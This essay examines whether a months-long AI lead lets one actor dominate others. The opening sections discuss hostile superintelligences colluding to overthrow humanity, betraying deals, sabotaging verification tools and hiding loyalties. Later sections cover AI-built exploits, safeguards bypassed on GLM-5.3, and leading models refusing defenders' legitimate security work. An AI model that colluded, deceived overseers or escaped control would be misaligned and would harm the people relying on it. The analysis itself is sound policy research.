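Several companies with nearly equal AI would be of little use as defenders if all their AIs were hostile. Demski thought all the AIs could be hostile even if there were hundreds or thousands of leading companies, because the companies would all use similar training methods and data. Finnveden added that several hostile superintelligences would probably be able to coordinate, overthrow humanity and divide the gains.

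Davidson asked why AIs conspiring to seize power would make a deal with each other rather than with humans. A single AI that sided with humans could expose all the others. Humans could also offer a reward through courts and contracts that they were committed to upholding. An AI breaking the law and lying to seize power would have more trouble convincing its fellow conspirators that it would keep its word. Davidson compared this to revolutions, whose leaders often turn on each other afterwards.

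Suppose three AIs plan to take over and share the world equally. Each expects a third, so a human offer of 40% should tempt any of them, if it believes the offer. Humans might be able to offer much less, because an AI that gained little from extra resources might accept a small, safe share.

Finnveden favoured trying such deals but did not expect them to be reliable. He thought it less than 50% likely that humans would credibly make a large offer, even if one would save humanity. A few people acting alone could not easily give an AI lasting legal rights. The AIs might also not need to trust each other's promises, because they could arrange for each to keep some power over the others after the takeover.

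Another participant, Thane Ruthenis, thought a deal with the superintelligence would be worthless to humans, because they could neither verify nor enforce it, and the superintelligence would betray them once it no longer needed them. If it gave them tools to check its behaviour, it would make sure the tools didn't work.

Humans would also have to decide which to believe if two superintelligences accused each other. Finnveden doubted that humans could do this once AI passed a certain level of capability. Davidson thought some evidence might still be easy to understand, such as an AI's attempt to copy itself out of its developer's control, or an experiment showing that it knew an answer and hid it. By the end of the exchange, Davidson accepted that superintelligent AIs would eventually get good at making useful deals and that humans might not.

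A year later, a commenter in the discussion of *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* made a similar point about governments and companies. The commenter argued that dividing power among several of them does not guarantee anyone else a share, because those who hold power can negotiate among themselves and leave everyone else out. One of the plan's authors replied that a group of governments, some of them democracies, would still be far less bad than one global dictator.

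No one has run an experiment with superintelligences that could settle any of this. Davidson's argument requires only one AI to defect, so it is less demanding than it first seems. But that AI has to believe humans will keep their word, and humans have to be able to use what it tells them. A trusted AI somewhat weaker than the conspirators could help with both, for example by checking the evidence.

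### Spreading AI across countries

By 2026 Kokotajlo's proposals had moved close to Buterin's on how evenly AI capability should be distributed. *AI 2040*, a plan he published with colleagues, aims to delay superintelligence until about 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it calls for the United States and China to agree to a verified slowdown, with several companies in several countries developing AI slowly and safely. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that these companies should have roughly equal AI, so that nobody controls an army of AIs much stronger than all the others.

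He does not think several companies in one country are enough. He told Lawfare that this is "a monopoly waiting to happen", because the government could take them all over. A country such as India, which would have no leading AI of its own, would also find little comfort in a few Chinese followers or in OpenAI being only weeks behind Anthropic.

The plan would also make companies publish how they train their models, which would help followers catch up and let outsiders look for hidden loyalties in the models. Kokotajlo gives the example of a chatbot with 100 million American users that secretly promotes its company's favourite candidate. A defender that relied on such a model could be badly misled even if its AI were as capable as the attacker's. Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance that governments will adopt the plan or something like it at only 5 to 20%.

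### Which disagreements are about months?

One way to sort these disagreements is to ask which problems would remain if the defenders' AI were exactly as good as the attacker's.

| Problem for the defenders | Would equally good AI solve it? |
|---|---|
| The stronger AI finds a strategy they miss | Mostly |
| They can't build physical defences in time | Partly, because they could start sooner |
| The leader absorbs or sabotages its rivals | Partly, because it would have less time to do so |
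| The attacker has far more factories and robots | No |
| Nobody pays for defences in advance | No |
| All the best AIs serve one coalition | No |
| The AIs of different companies collude | No |

Kokotajlo and Davidson disagree about whether a lead of months is enough mainly in the first three rows. Even there, Davidson's estimate that takeover would take years applies only if an independent defender survives long enough to use them. The delay Kokotajlo expects from making AI trustworthy connects the two kinds of problem, because a company that insists on loyal AI falls further behind one that does not.

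Some ways of shortening the lag also make the defenders' AI less independent. If a country rents the leader's best model for its defence and that model is hostile, the country will be relying on a hostile AI to protect it. Demski's worry about shared training data suggests that a company that distils the leader's model may also copy some of its faults. A government might do better to use a six-month-old model, trained differently by someone else, to check whether the leader's AI is sabotaging the government's defensive projects.

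## What has computer security shown so far?

For nearly five months in 2026, the AI models best at breaking into computers were available only through companies that wanted to prevent break-ins. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Z.ai let anyone download GLM-5.3, a model with similar abilities, at the end of August. This period is the best real test so far of a lead measured in months. It tested the easier case, in which defenders have the better AI and must protect their systems before attackers catch up.

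### Project Glasswing

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it thought no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. About 50 organisations used the model through Project Glasswing to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic set aside free use worth $100 million for them and other defenders.

Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) on 22 May that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Several partners were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which runs part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, of which 400 were serious.

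Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Volunteers maintain many of them. The number of flaws fell sharply at each step between discovery and repair:

| Serious flaws in open-source projects, by 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview reported | 6,202 |
| People had checked | 1,752 |
| Checkers confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Checkers confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
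| Anthropic had passed on to maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers had fixed | 75 |

Finding flaws used to be the slow part, but according to Anthropic, the human work of checking them, reporting them and writing fixes now takes longer. Some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, but that figure probably leaves out the slowest cases, since maintainers had not yet fixed most of the flaws.

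Anthropic expected many more fixes to follow, because maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But progress was still slow in September, when Garrity (2026) reviewed the company's public records in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. By then Anthropic had recorded 26,153 possible flaws of all severities and had told maintainers about roughly a tenth of them. One of its records listed 202 as fixed and another listed 421, and Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, could not reconcile the two. Even if 421 is right, maintainers had fixed only about one in six of the flaws reported to them. At that pace, working through the whole list would take decades.

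Many entries on the list matter less than they first seemed to. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% serious and the maintainers 51.3%. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received five reports and found that one described a real vulnerability. Security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not explain. He also rejected the claim that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do.

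Companies that repair their own code have moved much faster, and they don't have to persuade a volunteer to read a report. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy, to fix more than 2,100 flaws. In these cases, repair time seems to have depended more on who was responsible for the software than on how good the AI was.

### Mozilla and Firefox

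The browser maker Mozilla had enough people to fix the flaws the model found. Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox over two weeks in February. Mozilla then searched with an early version of Mythos Preview, and Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws that this model found. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* rates 180 of these as high severity, meaning that normal browsing could trigger them. With more than 100 people contributing code, Mozilla fixed a total of 423 security flaws in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

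This is evidence against Schneier's view of the model, but Mozilla had also improved its search methods since February, so the comparison doesn't isolate the model's effect. A high-severity flaw also doesn't guarantee a successful attack, because Firefox has several layers of protection and an attacker usually needs to defeat more than one.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that cheap discovery of flaws favours defenders in the long run. An attacker needs only one flaw and could always spend months of expert work looking for it, while the defender had to protect everything. If AI can find the same flaw for very little money, the defender can find it too and fix it before release. Mozilla also writes that flaws are finite and that it had seen none that an elite human researcher could not have found. It concludes that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

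As in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, this works only if defenders find flaws faster than programmers add them. Mozilla warns that programs written with AI could become too complicated for people to understand, and that the number of flaws might then grow as fast as the ability to find them. It also says it has not yet found every flaw in Firefox.

Mozilla fixed these 271 flaws in time, with about four months to spare. Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February. The fixes reached users about two months after that date, and GLM-5.3 became available for download about six months after it. But Firefox has a paid security team and updates itself on hundreds of millions of computers, and much of the world's software has neither.

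One of Mozilla's defences, built without frontier AI, held against Mythos Preview, the best model of its day. A few years before the model existed, Mozilla's engineers had redesigned part of the browser to rule out one kind of problem instead of fixing it case by case. Their records show that Mythos Preview tried many times to exploit that kind of problem and failed.

### When a fix helps the attacker

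Publishing a fix shows attackers that there was a flaw and roughly where it was. Anyone who has not installed the fix is still exposed. Attackers used to need weeks of expert work to use this information, so most people had time to update. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, tested how much of that time is left.

Researchers at Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security fixes for Firefox. For 8 of them, it built a working exploit, a program that uses a flaw to take control. The first took less than an hour, and all 8 took about 12 hours. Mozilla took a median of 19 days to ship the 18 fixes to users after publishing them in its code. The test covered only one component of Firefox running on its own, so the exploits would not have been enough to attack a real user.

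The model also did well on Windows, whose source code is not public. It used 21 fixes to build 8 exploits that gave an ordinary user account full control of the test machine, at an average cost of about $2,000. Microsoft's automatic update service typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of an organisation's computers, and forces a restart on day 11. Xiao and colleagues calculate that the model would have finished all eight exploits before any of those computers received the update. Microsoft had described 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those.

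Weaker models did much worse than Mythos Preview. On the Firefox fixes, Opus 4.8 built two exploits and Opus 4.6 built one. A small lead in AI therefore made a large difference to an attacker, and withholding Mythos Preview probably protected people for a while.

Earlier in the year, Anthropic had found that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, which it managed only twice in several hundred attempts. The company said this gap gave defenders the advantage but was unlikely to last. Mythos Preview narrowed the gap within months, and by autumn an open-weight model had done so too.

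In October, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) reported in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that they and their colleagues at Epoch AI had tested GLM-5.3 against complete versions of Firefox. They gave the model only the information available when each version came out. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. A user could have lost files and saved passwords just by visiting a web page. Each success took 12 to 48 hours and cost about $1,000 in computing, although the whole Firefox project cost over $100,000, including setting up a realistic test.

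Ament and colleagues spent about as much on Google's Chrome browser and never succeeded. They do not consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because a better model or better instructions might have worked. They make no claim about whether open-weight models favour attackers or defenders overall.

The attacks on the newest Firefox versions also relied on a flaw that nobody had made public. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, after the researchers reported it. Firefox is one of the most carefully checked programs, yet six months after Mozilla's 271 fixes it still contained a flaw that a downloadable model could exploit.

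A head start does little against this kind of attack. Each new fix starts a race between the attackers and the release that brings the fix to users, and since August the attackers have had a model that is good enough. How far they are behind the frontier now matters much less than whether users get the fix before the attack is ready. Firefox and Chrome now both ship updates every week. If Mozilla published fixes evenly through the week and included each one in the next release, an attacker who needed 48 hours would still be ready before the release for about five fixes in seven.

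Early access may even increase the danger for people who are slow to update. Projects like Glasswing produce thousands of fixes, and each could help attackers find the flaw it repairs. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and then shipping them faster, which Mozilla and Google could do without better AI.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

As a precaution, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks after announcing the model on 14 August, and let selected security partners try it under controlled conditions. According to Axios, the company also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs and said its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws.

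American companies limit access for longer. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that when OpenAI prepared to release its Astra model in September, it planned to limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first.

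Two weeks is little time to repair software. Suppose one of Z.ai's partners found a flaw on the first day and reported it immediately. If the maintainers took Anthropic's average time, they would finish the fix on day 14, just as the weights came out. Even if the fix then spread as fast as a Windows update, it would not reach most computers until around day 21. This timeline includes no time to check the report or to fix other flaws first. The delay mainly helped organisations that could repair their own systems within days.

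GLM-5.3's own safeguards did not add much time either. Fasano and colleagues used simple methods to get past them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same methods failed against Claude models with safeguards. GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, close to Mythos Preview's 56 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

On 27 August, around the time the weights came out, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, published an open letter on the threat from AI-enabled attacks. They warned of "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They thought organisations had only months to prepare, and were especially worried about hospitals and water treatment plants.

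No flood of attacks was visible by early October. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who noted on 6 October that, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. This counts against the most alarming predictions. But a month is a short time, and victims often cannot tell which model an attacker used. Criminals may also need longer than researchers because, to profit from an exploit, they still have to choose targets, reach them and avoid detection.

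### Hugging Face's defence

One company has already reported defending itself with an open-weight model. In July, models from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes the break-in as inadvertent and reports that OpenAI later admitted it could have reacted sooner. Hugging Face wanted AI to help it investigate, but safeguards in the leading American models blocked its requests, so it used Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2.

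GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by several months, so Hugging Face got useful help from AI that was probably weaker than the attacker's. The alternative was no help at all. This is only one case, and investigating a break-in may be much easier than preventing one.

The nonprofit SaferAI ran into similar refusals when it tested models on hacking. Opus 4.7 refused so many tasks that SaferAI couldn't complete the test, while GLM-5.2 refused none, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic has a programme that lets verified security professionals work without some of the safeguards, which should help defenders who sign up before they need it.

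Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stopped one attack could stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated. He says that a hospital can't change its methods in a week, as a ransomware gang can. The patch studies support Papadatos where protection depends on installing updates. Delangue's argument is stronger for companies like his own, whose skilled staff can act on the AI's findings the same day.

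### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. If a method turns out to be weak, everyone who uses it has to replace it, so fixing one program is not enough.

AI models began to find weaknesses in cryptographic methods during 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two improved attacks found with Mythos Preview, each on a different method. One method was a candidate for future use and the other was a deliberately weakened version of a common method, so neither attack affected any working system.

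In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The companies promptly told the US government, consulted it about what to publish, and restricted access to the findings. They have not released their methods or the dates of the discoveries, and they do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public.

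Replacements already exist, and governments and companies have been moving to them. These newer methods, called post-quantum cryptography, are designed to withstand quantum computers, and the weaknesses do not affect the American standards for them. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of sensitive government systems to speed up the move. The agency also disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some systems in use, according to gHale's *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). The same day, eight large companies, including Amazon, Apple and Google, supported faster migration in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), but they did not agree on a deadline.

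The planned dates for completing the move to quantum-resistant encryption are years apart. Anthropic and OpenAI now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned, and to finish their critical systems sooner. Google's target is 2029. The US government's deadline is 2030, which an executive order had already moved up from 2035, according to Otto (2026) in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

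Outsiders don't know how long a rival would need to find the same weaknesses. If it took four to seven months from the announcement, the lag AISI measured for hacking, the rival would succeed between April and July 2027. By then Anthropic and OpenAI should have finished or nearly finished. Google would have at least a year and a half to go if it kept to its target, and parts of the federal government could be exposed for more than two years.

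The lag in hacking may be a poor guide to how long a rival would need to match these mathematical discoveries. It might need much longer, because the companies used unreleased models. But two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third could too, and any rival now knows there is something to look for. If the weaknesses make it possible to read encrypted messages, migration also won't protect all the messages sent before it, because an opponent could record them now and read them once it has found the method.

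In July, Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at this work, unless it undermined all the hard problems on which cryptography rests. The world was already replacing its old cryptographic methods, so AI could test the new ones before everyone depended on them.

A few days before the joint statement, Anthropic published separate research on the mathematics behind two of the new standards. Anthropic found no practical way to break them but became "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. Defenders may therefore have to replace their cryptography again, and the NSA, in its advice, puts as much weight on making methods easy to replace as on choosing strong ones. A follower that can swap methods in a month needs far less warning than one that takes four years.

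### Rollout times and the lag

The cases of 2026 give real figures for the timing condition, at least for attackers who start behind.

| Defence | Time to roll it out | Time attackers need | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox's 271 fixes | About 2 months | About 6 months | In time |
| Fixes to open-source projects | Incomplete after 5 months | About 6 months | Mostly late |
| A routine Firefox fix in early 2026 | 19 days | 1 to 12 hours | Late |
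| A routine Windows fix | 7 to 11 days | Hours | Late |
| New cryptography at Anthropic and OpenAI | Up to 7 months | 4 to 7 months (assumed) | Close |
| New cryptography in the US government | 3 to 4 years | 4 to 7 months (assumed) | Late |

The six months in the first two rows run from Anthropic's first internal use of Mythos Preview to the release of GLM-5.3's weights. The times for routine fixes apply only to the flaws that Mythos Preview exploited, fewer than half of those tested.

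A head start of about half a year was enough for a defender that controlled its own software, had staff to spare and could update its users automatically, but not for volunteers with a long queue of reports. Doubling the head start would not have solved the problem of routine fixes, where attackers with a good enough model need hours and defenders need days. Faster releases would help with that, as would software with fewer flaws. Xiao and colleagues recommend moving important components to programming languages that prevent whole classes of mistakes.

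### If the leader had been hostile

In all these cases, the leader in AI helped the defenders. Anthropic gave its best hacking model to the people it could have attacked, and both Anthropic and OpenAI reported the weaknesses they found in cryptography instead of using them. A leader trying to dominate others would do neither. Its opponents would have to find the flaws with weaker AI, and they might not know to look for them.

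Mozilla's results give a rough idea of what the weaker AI would miss. Its engineers had already searched parts of Firefox with Opus 4.6, which came out about two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview then found 271 more flaws. A hostile leader would have had some of these to itself for at least the six weeks between first using the model and announcing it. The figure of 271 probably overstates the newer model's effect, because Mozilla had not finished searching with the older one. Mozilla also had to set up its search system first, and that system kept finding flaws in Firefox when it ran on other models.

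A hostile leader could also have kept the cryptographic weaknesses secret until someone else found them. In this case a second company did find them, but it had its own frontier laboratory. A leader with no close rival might have kept such a secret until its opponents moved to new standards for some other reason, which for the US government could have meant 2030.

The events of 2026 do not show how much damage such a leader could have done, because nobody used these abilities against a whole country at once. In an emergency, Mozilla and Microsoft would also probably ship fixes faster than the routine times in the table, since both can release urgent fixes outside their normal schedules. Factories and hospitals would find it harder to hurry, because some of their machines can be updated only during fixed maintenance periods or by the manufacturer.

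## Does the answer change for biology, weapons and nuclear forces?

A software fix can reach millions of computers in a day, but air filters, drones and submarines take longer to manufacture and deploy. Attackers who rely on physical weapons also have to build and deploy them. How much a few months' lag in AI matters therefore depends on which side has more to build and on what the defender built before the attack.

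### Biology

To defend against an engineered pandemic, Buterin wants buildings to have air filters, better ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps. He also wants sensors that tell people within hours that they are infected, and others that read the genetic sequences of viruses in the environment. PCR tests could not detect a new virus, because they look for sequences that scientists already know. He also hopes that, soon after a new disease is discovered, local factories could make treatments that prepare the immune system for it.

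*My response to AI 2027* guesses that better air could cut the spread of a disease fourfold, early warning threefold, and even a crude boost to the immune system 1.5-fold. Multiplied together, these make an 18-fold cut. It puts the total at perhaps 10 to 20 times and expects this to stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. For measles, that is true only near the top of the range. Someone with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so after a tenfold cut each case would still infect more than one person.

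The 18-fold cut also depends on everyone having the protection. Suppose each case of a new disease infects three others, and the protection covers only some contacts. The disease keeps spreading unless coverage reaches about 71%. At 50% coverage, each case still infects 1.6 others, and at 1% that number barely falls from three. In the discussion Kokotajlo started, the commenter Viliam guessed that less than 1% of people would be prepared. If so, some of them might survive, but they would not slow the pandemic for anyone else.

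Lamps that emit far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light, seem to work. Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC* describes a 2022 test in which the lamps, run within the safety limits for people, removed 98.4% of the airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber. Ventilation would have to replace all the air 184 times an hour to do as well, and American operating theatres need only 20 changes an hour. Ordinary rooms, with furniture and people in them, may be harder to clean than a test chamber.

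Few buildings have such lamps, and the reasons have little to do with AI. *Are far-UVC interventions overhyped*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes an estimate that current systems cost too much to install at scale, though the price could fall a lot. *Exploring far-UVC* adds that no regulator oversees the lamps. Anyone can sell them, but no company wants to pay for the clinical research that would persuade cautious institutions to buy them. If it took five years to equip a country's buildings, a six-month lag in AI would lengthen the wait by only a tenth. A country can also start now, because filters and lamps already exist.

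Vaccines depend more on the lag, because nobody can design one for a new disease until the disease is identified. The 100 Days Mission, an international effort, aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of a new threat's discovery. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months. *Realising the 100 Days Mission* (2026), from CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccine development, calls this a record but still not quick enough.

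An outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of Ebola virus, tested the system again in 2026. CEPI's *100 days into the BDBV response* (2026) reported that, after 100 days, preparations were still under way to make a vaccine available once the trials ended. It concluded that the speed of a response depends on what is already in place on the first day. Less may be in place than before, as IPPS's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026), from the secretariat that monitors the mission, warned in January that readiness was becoming more fragile.

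An invented example shows how a lag in AI compares with a lack of equipment. Suppose that only frontier AI can design a vaccine against a new disease, and that the vaccine then takes 100 days to reach people. A defender four months behind needs about 220 days. Infections double every ten days without clean air and every thirty days with it.

| Defender | Growth in infections before the vaccine arrives |
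|---|---|
| Frontier AI, no clean air | 1,000-fold |
| Frontier AI, clean air | 10-fold |
| AI four months behind, no clean air | 4 million-fold, or until nearly everyone has been exposed |
| AI four months behind, clean air | 160-fold |

A defender with older AI and clean air does better here than one with the best AI and no preparation. But the lag still makes the outcome 16 times worse for a defender that has prepared, and far worse for one that hasn't. Buterin expects a full biological war with AI to be extremely dangerous whatever people do. He argues only that it would not be the clean victory that *AI 2027* describes.

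### Robots, drones and factories

A leader that wants to win with conventional weapons has to build factories and use them to make the robots and drones it has designed. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note from Forethought, consider how fast this could go if robots built the factories that make more robots. They expect such growth to start after AI has begun to speed up its own research, and to be slower at first. Once developers have trained an AI, they can run millions of copies, but making millions of humanoid robots would take years, even with a perfect design.

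Production could rise before there were many robots, because AI could direct human workers through phones with cameras and microphones. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this would raise physical output about tenfold. In their estimate, workers would become about twice as productive, firms would be run three times as well, and office workers who had lost their jobs to AI might double the manual workforce.

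If its output jumped tenfold overnight, the leader could make as many weapons in six months as it would have made in five years at the old rate. If output instead rose tenfold steadily over two years, the leader would never make more than about 3.3 times as much per month as an equally large follower six months behind. A gradual rise seems more likely, since people and regulations would have to adapt.

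After that, growth would depend on robots. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that with plenty of AI to do the thinking, today's technology could double it in about a year. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar figure using American government tables that record what 402 industries buy from one another. He estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output in about a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. Starting from today's economy, however, he expects the first doubling of total production to take several years, and that of electricity generation to take about four.

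Binder points out that if output doubles every year, a two-year head start gives the leader four times the production. By the same calculation, a six-month lead gives 1.4 times and a four-month lead gives 1.3 times. A follower with a somewhat larger industrial base could make up for either of these shorter leads.

A Chinese follower could also build faster than an American leader. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up*, estimate that with unlimited money a new robot factory would take 6 to 9 months in China and two years or more in most Western countries. If the follower started building six months after the leader, its factory would open 12 to 15 months after the leader's start, while the leader's would open after 24 months or more. The leader could avoid falling behind by converting car plants, which takes 6 to 10 months, but it would then be only 2 to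 9 months ahead.

A short lead would be worth more later on, because robots would get cheaper as factories made more of them. If costs fall as they have in the economy as a whole, the growth rate doubles after every three doublings in the number of robots. For two countries that start out equal, the leader's advantage would then look roughly like this:

| Stage of the build-up | Robots double every | Leader's robots compared with a follower six months behind |
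|---|---|---|
| First 3 years | 12 months | 1.4 times as many |
| Next 18 months | 6 months | 2 times as many |
| Next 9 months | 3 months | 4 times as many |

By the time a six-month lead gives a fourfold advantage, the build-up has lasted more than four and a half years and the leader has at least 64 times its original number of robots. Rivals would have noticed growth on that scale. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that an industrial explosion would visibly change the landscape, which gives other states time to respond. Analysts have already used satellite images to estimate the size of a Chinese data centre, and a country full of new factories, mines and power lines would be much easier to see.

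The factories' purpose would be harder to see. Binder notes that the same machines can build drones or houses, and Ford converted a large plant from petrol to electric cars in 8 to 10 months. A rival might watch the leader build civilian factories for years, then get less than a year's warning that they had switched to weapons. The rival would be safer if it expanded its own industry as soon as it saw the leader doing so.

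Drones would give the least warning. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16 million civilian and military drones in 2025, and that it could make 100 to 200 million a year by the end of 2030 if demand surged at the end of 2027. Ukraine showed that small workshops can raise production without special factories. Humanoid robots need more preparation, because the world made about 16,000 in 2025 and the supply of precision gears would currently limit production to about 500,000 a year. These estimates leave out robots that build robots and assume that ordinary people run the factories, so a superintelligent planner might exceed them.

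A slightly better AI could also win battles with the same weapons. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026, OpenAI) describes military traps that only a planner who looks far enough ahead can see. For example, a supply route might seem best for eight moves and lead to disaster on the ninth. An AI that plans eight moves ahead would take the route, while one that plans ten ahead would avoid it. In this case a small capability gap could matter a great deal, and rivals couldn't detect it by looking for new factories. But real wars are less predictable, and planning further ahead helps less if chance upsets the plan after three moves.

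### Why nuclear weapons protect a state with weaker AI

A state that is losing the race to build robots may still be able to destroy the leading state's cities. Its protection is a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Winter-Levy points out that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic strength, yet have had little success forcing it to do anything it strongly opposes.

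Submarines are usually the hardest part of a nuclear force to find, so Pruet and colleagues use them to illustrate what faster science could do. They imagine that by 2030 AI has made research on undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040, the field would have made a century's worth of progress. The last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have gone on its first patrol, but submarine detection would already be fifty years ahead of where planners had expected it to be when that submarine retired.

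At that speed, a six-month lag equals five years of research on sensing. But a rival with equally good AI would also be vulnerable, because new submarines take years to build. The scenario is only an illustration, and faster research does not guarantee that submarines will become easy to detect. Pruet and colleagues suggest that AI might find superconductors that make very sensitive magnetic detectors practical. As of February 2026, they knew of no confirmed breakthrough.

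Winter-Levy gives several reasons why submarines may stay hidden. They operate in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar. Sound travels further, but modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Navies could also jam sensors or play recordings of submarines to create false targets. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the United States was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier and had to pass through narrow straits. Even then, according to Winter-Levy, it never came close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union.

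The attacker has to find and destroy nearly everything at once, because a single submarine may carry up to 200 warheads. The next table shows how hard that is if success against each target is independent of the others.

| Chance of destroying each target | Chance of destroying all 10 | Chance of destroying all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Successes would not be independent. A new sensor that finds one submarine might find them all, and a decoy that fools it once might fool it every time. This makes both complete success and complete failure more likely than the table suggests.

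The attacker can't find out in advance which it will be. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, asked the podcast's listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president might not believe it, and no one could test the claim by destroying a few of them. Testing malware on a rival's real nuclear command network could look like the start of an attack. The attacker could practise on a copy, but the copy would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system.

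Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed them, summarises their view that even if AI made a first strike 95% effective, the stakes would not change. China has about 600 warheads, so a strike that destroyed 95% of them would leave about 30. If 95% instead means the chance of destroying every warhead, the attacker accepts a one-in-twenty chance of losing many of its cities.

Some strategists think even partial success would be valuable, a view they call damage limitation. They argue that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and that a state that could limit its losses might make more believable threats. Winter-Levy says damage limitation has long been American policy, though most academics think anything short of full success is pointless. If the strategists are right, a lead in AI could give a state more bargaining power well before it could disarm anyone.

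A nuclear force can protect a state with much weaker AI because the state has already built it and can often improve it cheaply. An army can hide missiles on trucks, for example, by putting nets over roads, building decoys or driving the trucks faster. Because none of this requires frontier AI, the lag *L* drops out of the inequality for the required lead, and the defender needs only enough time to notice the threat and respond. But these measures make accidents more likely, especially if commanders also let junior officers launch missiles when an attack cuts them off from their leaders.

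### What could end that protection?

The most dangerous advance would be a way to track every submarine and mobile missile at once without the rival knowing. Winter-Levy thinks a sudden improvement in AI data analysis might go unnoticed, because the United States already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read. Filling the ocean with sensors would be much easier to notice. An unnoticed breakthrough is therefore a greater threat to missiles on trucks, which satellites already photograph, than to submarines. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, so it would have more to fear from a breakthrough at sea than from one on land.

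Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to disrupt a rival's command of its nuclear forces. Hacking alone would probably not be enough. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, and British submarines carry sealed letters that may contain orders to retaliate if the country has been destroyed. But an attack that delayed the order to launch by a few hours would give the attacker more time to find the remaining missiles.

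*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that the main obstacle to a disarming strike has always been cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, attacking is cheaper than defending. AI that does most of the engineering might cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, while a rival without such AI still pays $1 million per missile. The leader could then afford radar satellites to look for submarines' wakes, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Pimpale thinks this could happen by the mid-2030s.

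Pimpale's own figures make the hundredfold fall in cost in his interceptor example look optimistic. At two rocket companies he examines, research and administration make up about half to 70% of spending, so if AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A hundredfold fall would also require far cheaper parts and manufacturing. He does expect parts to get cheaper. For example, a device that satellites use to work out which way they are pointing can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand.

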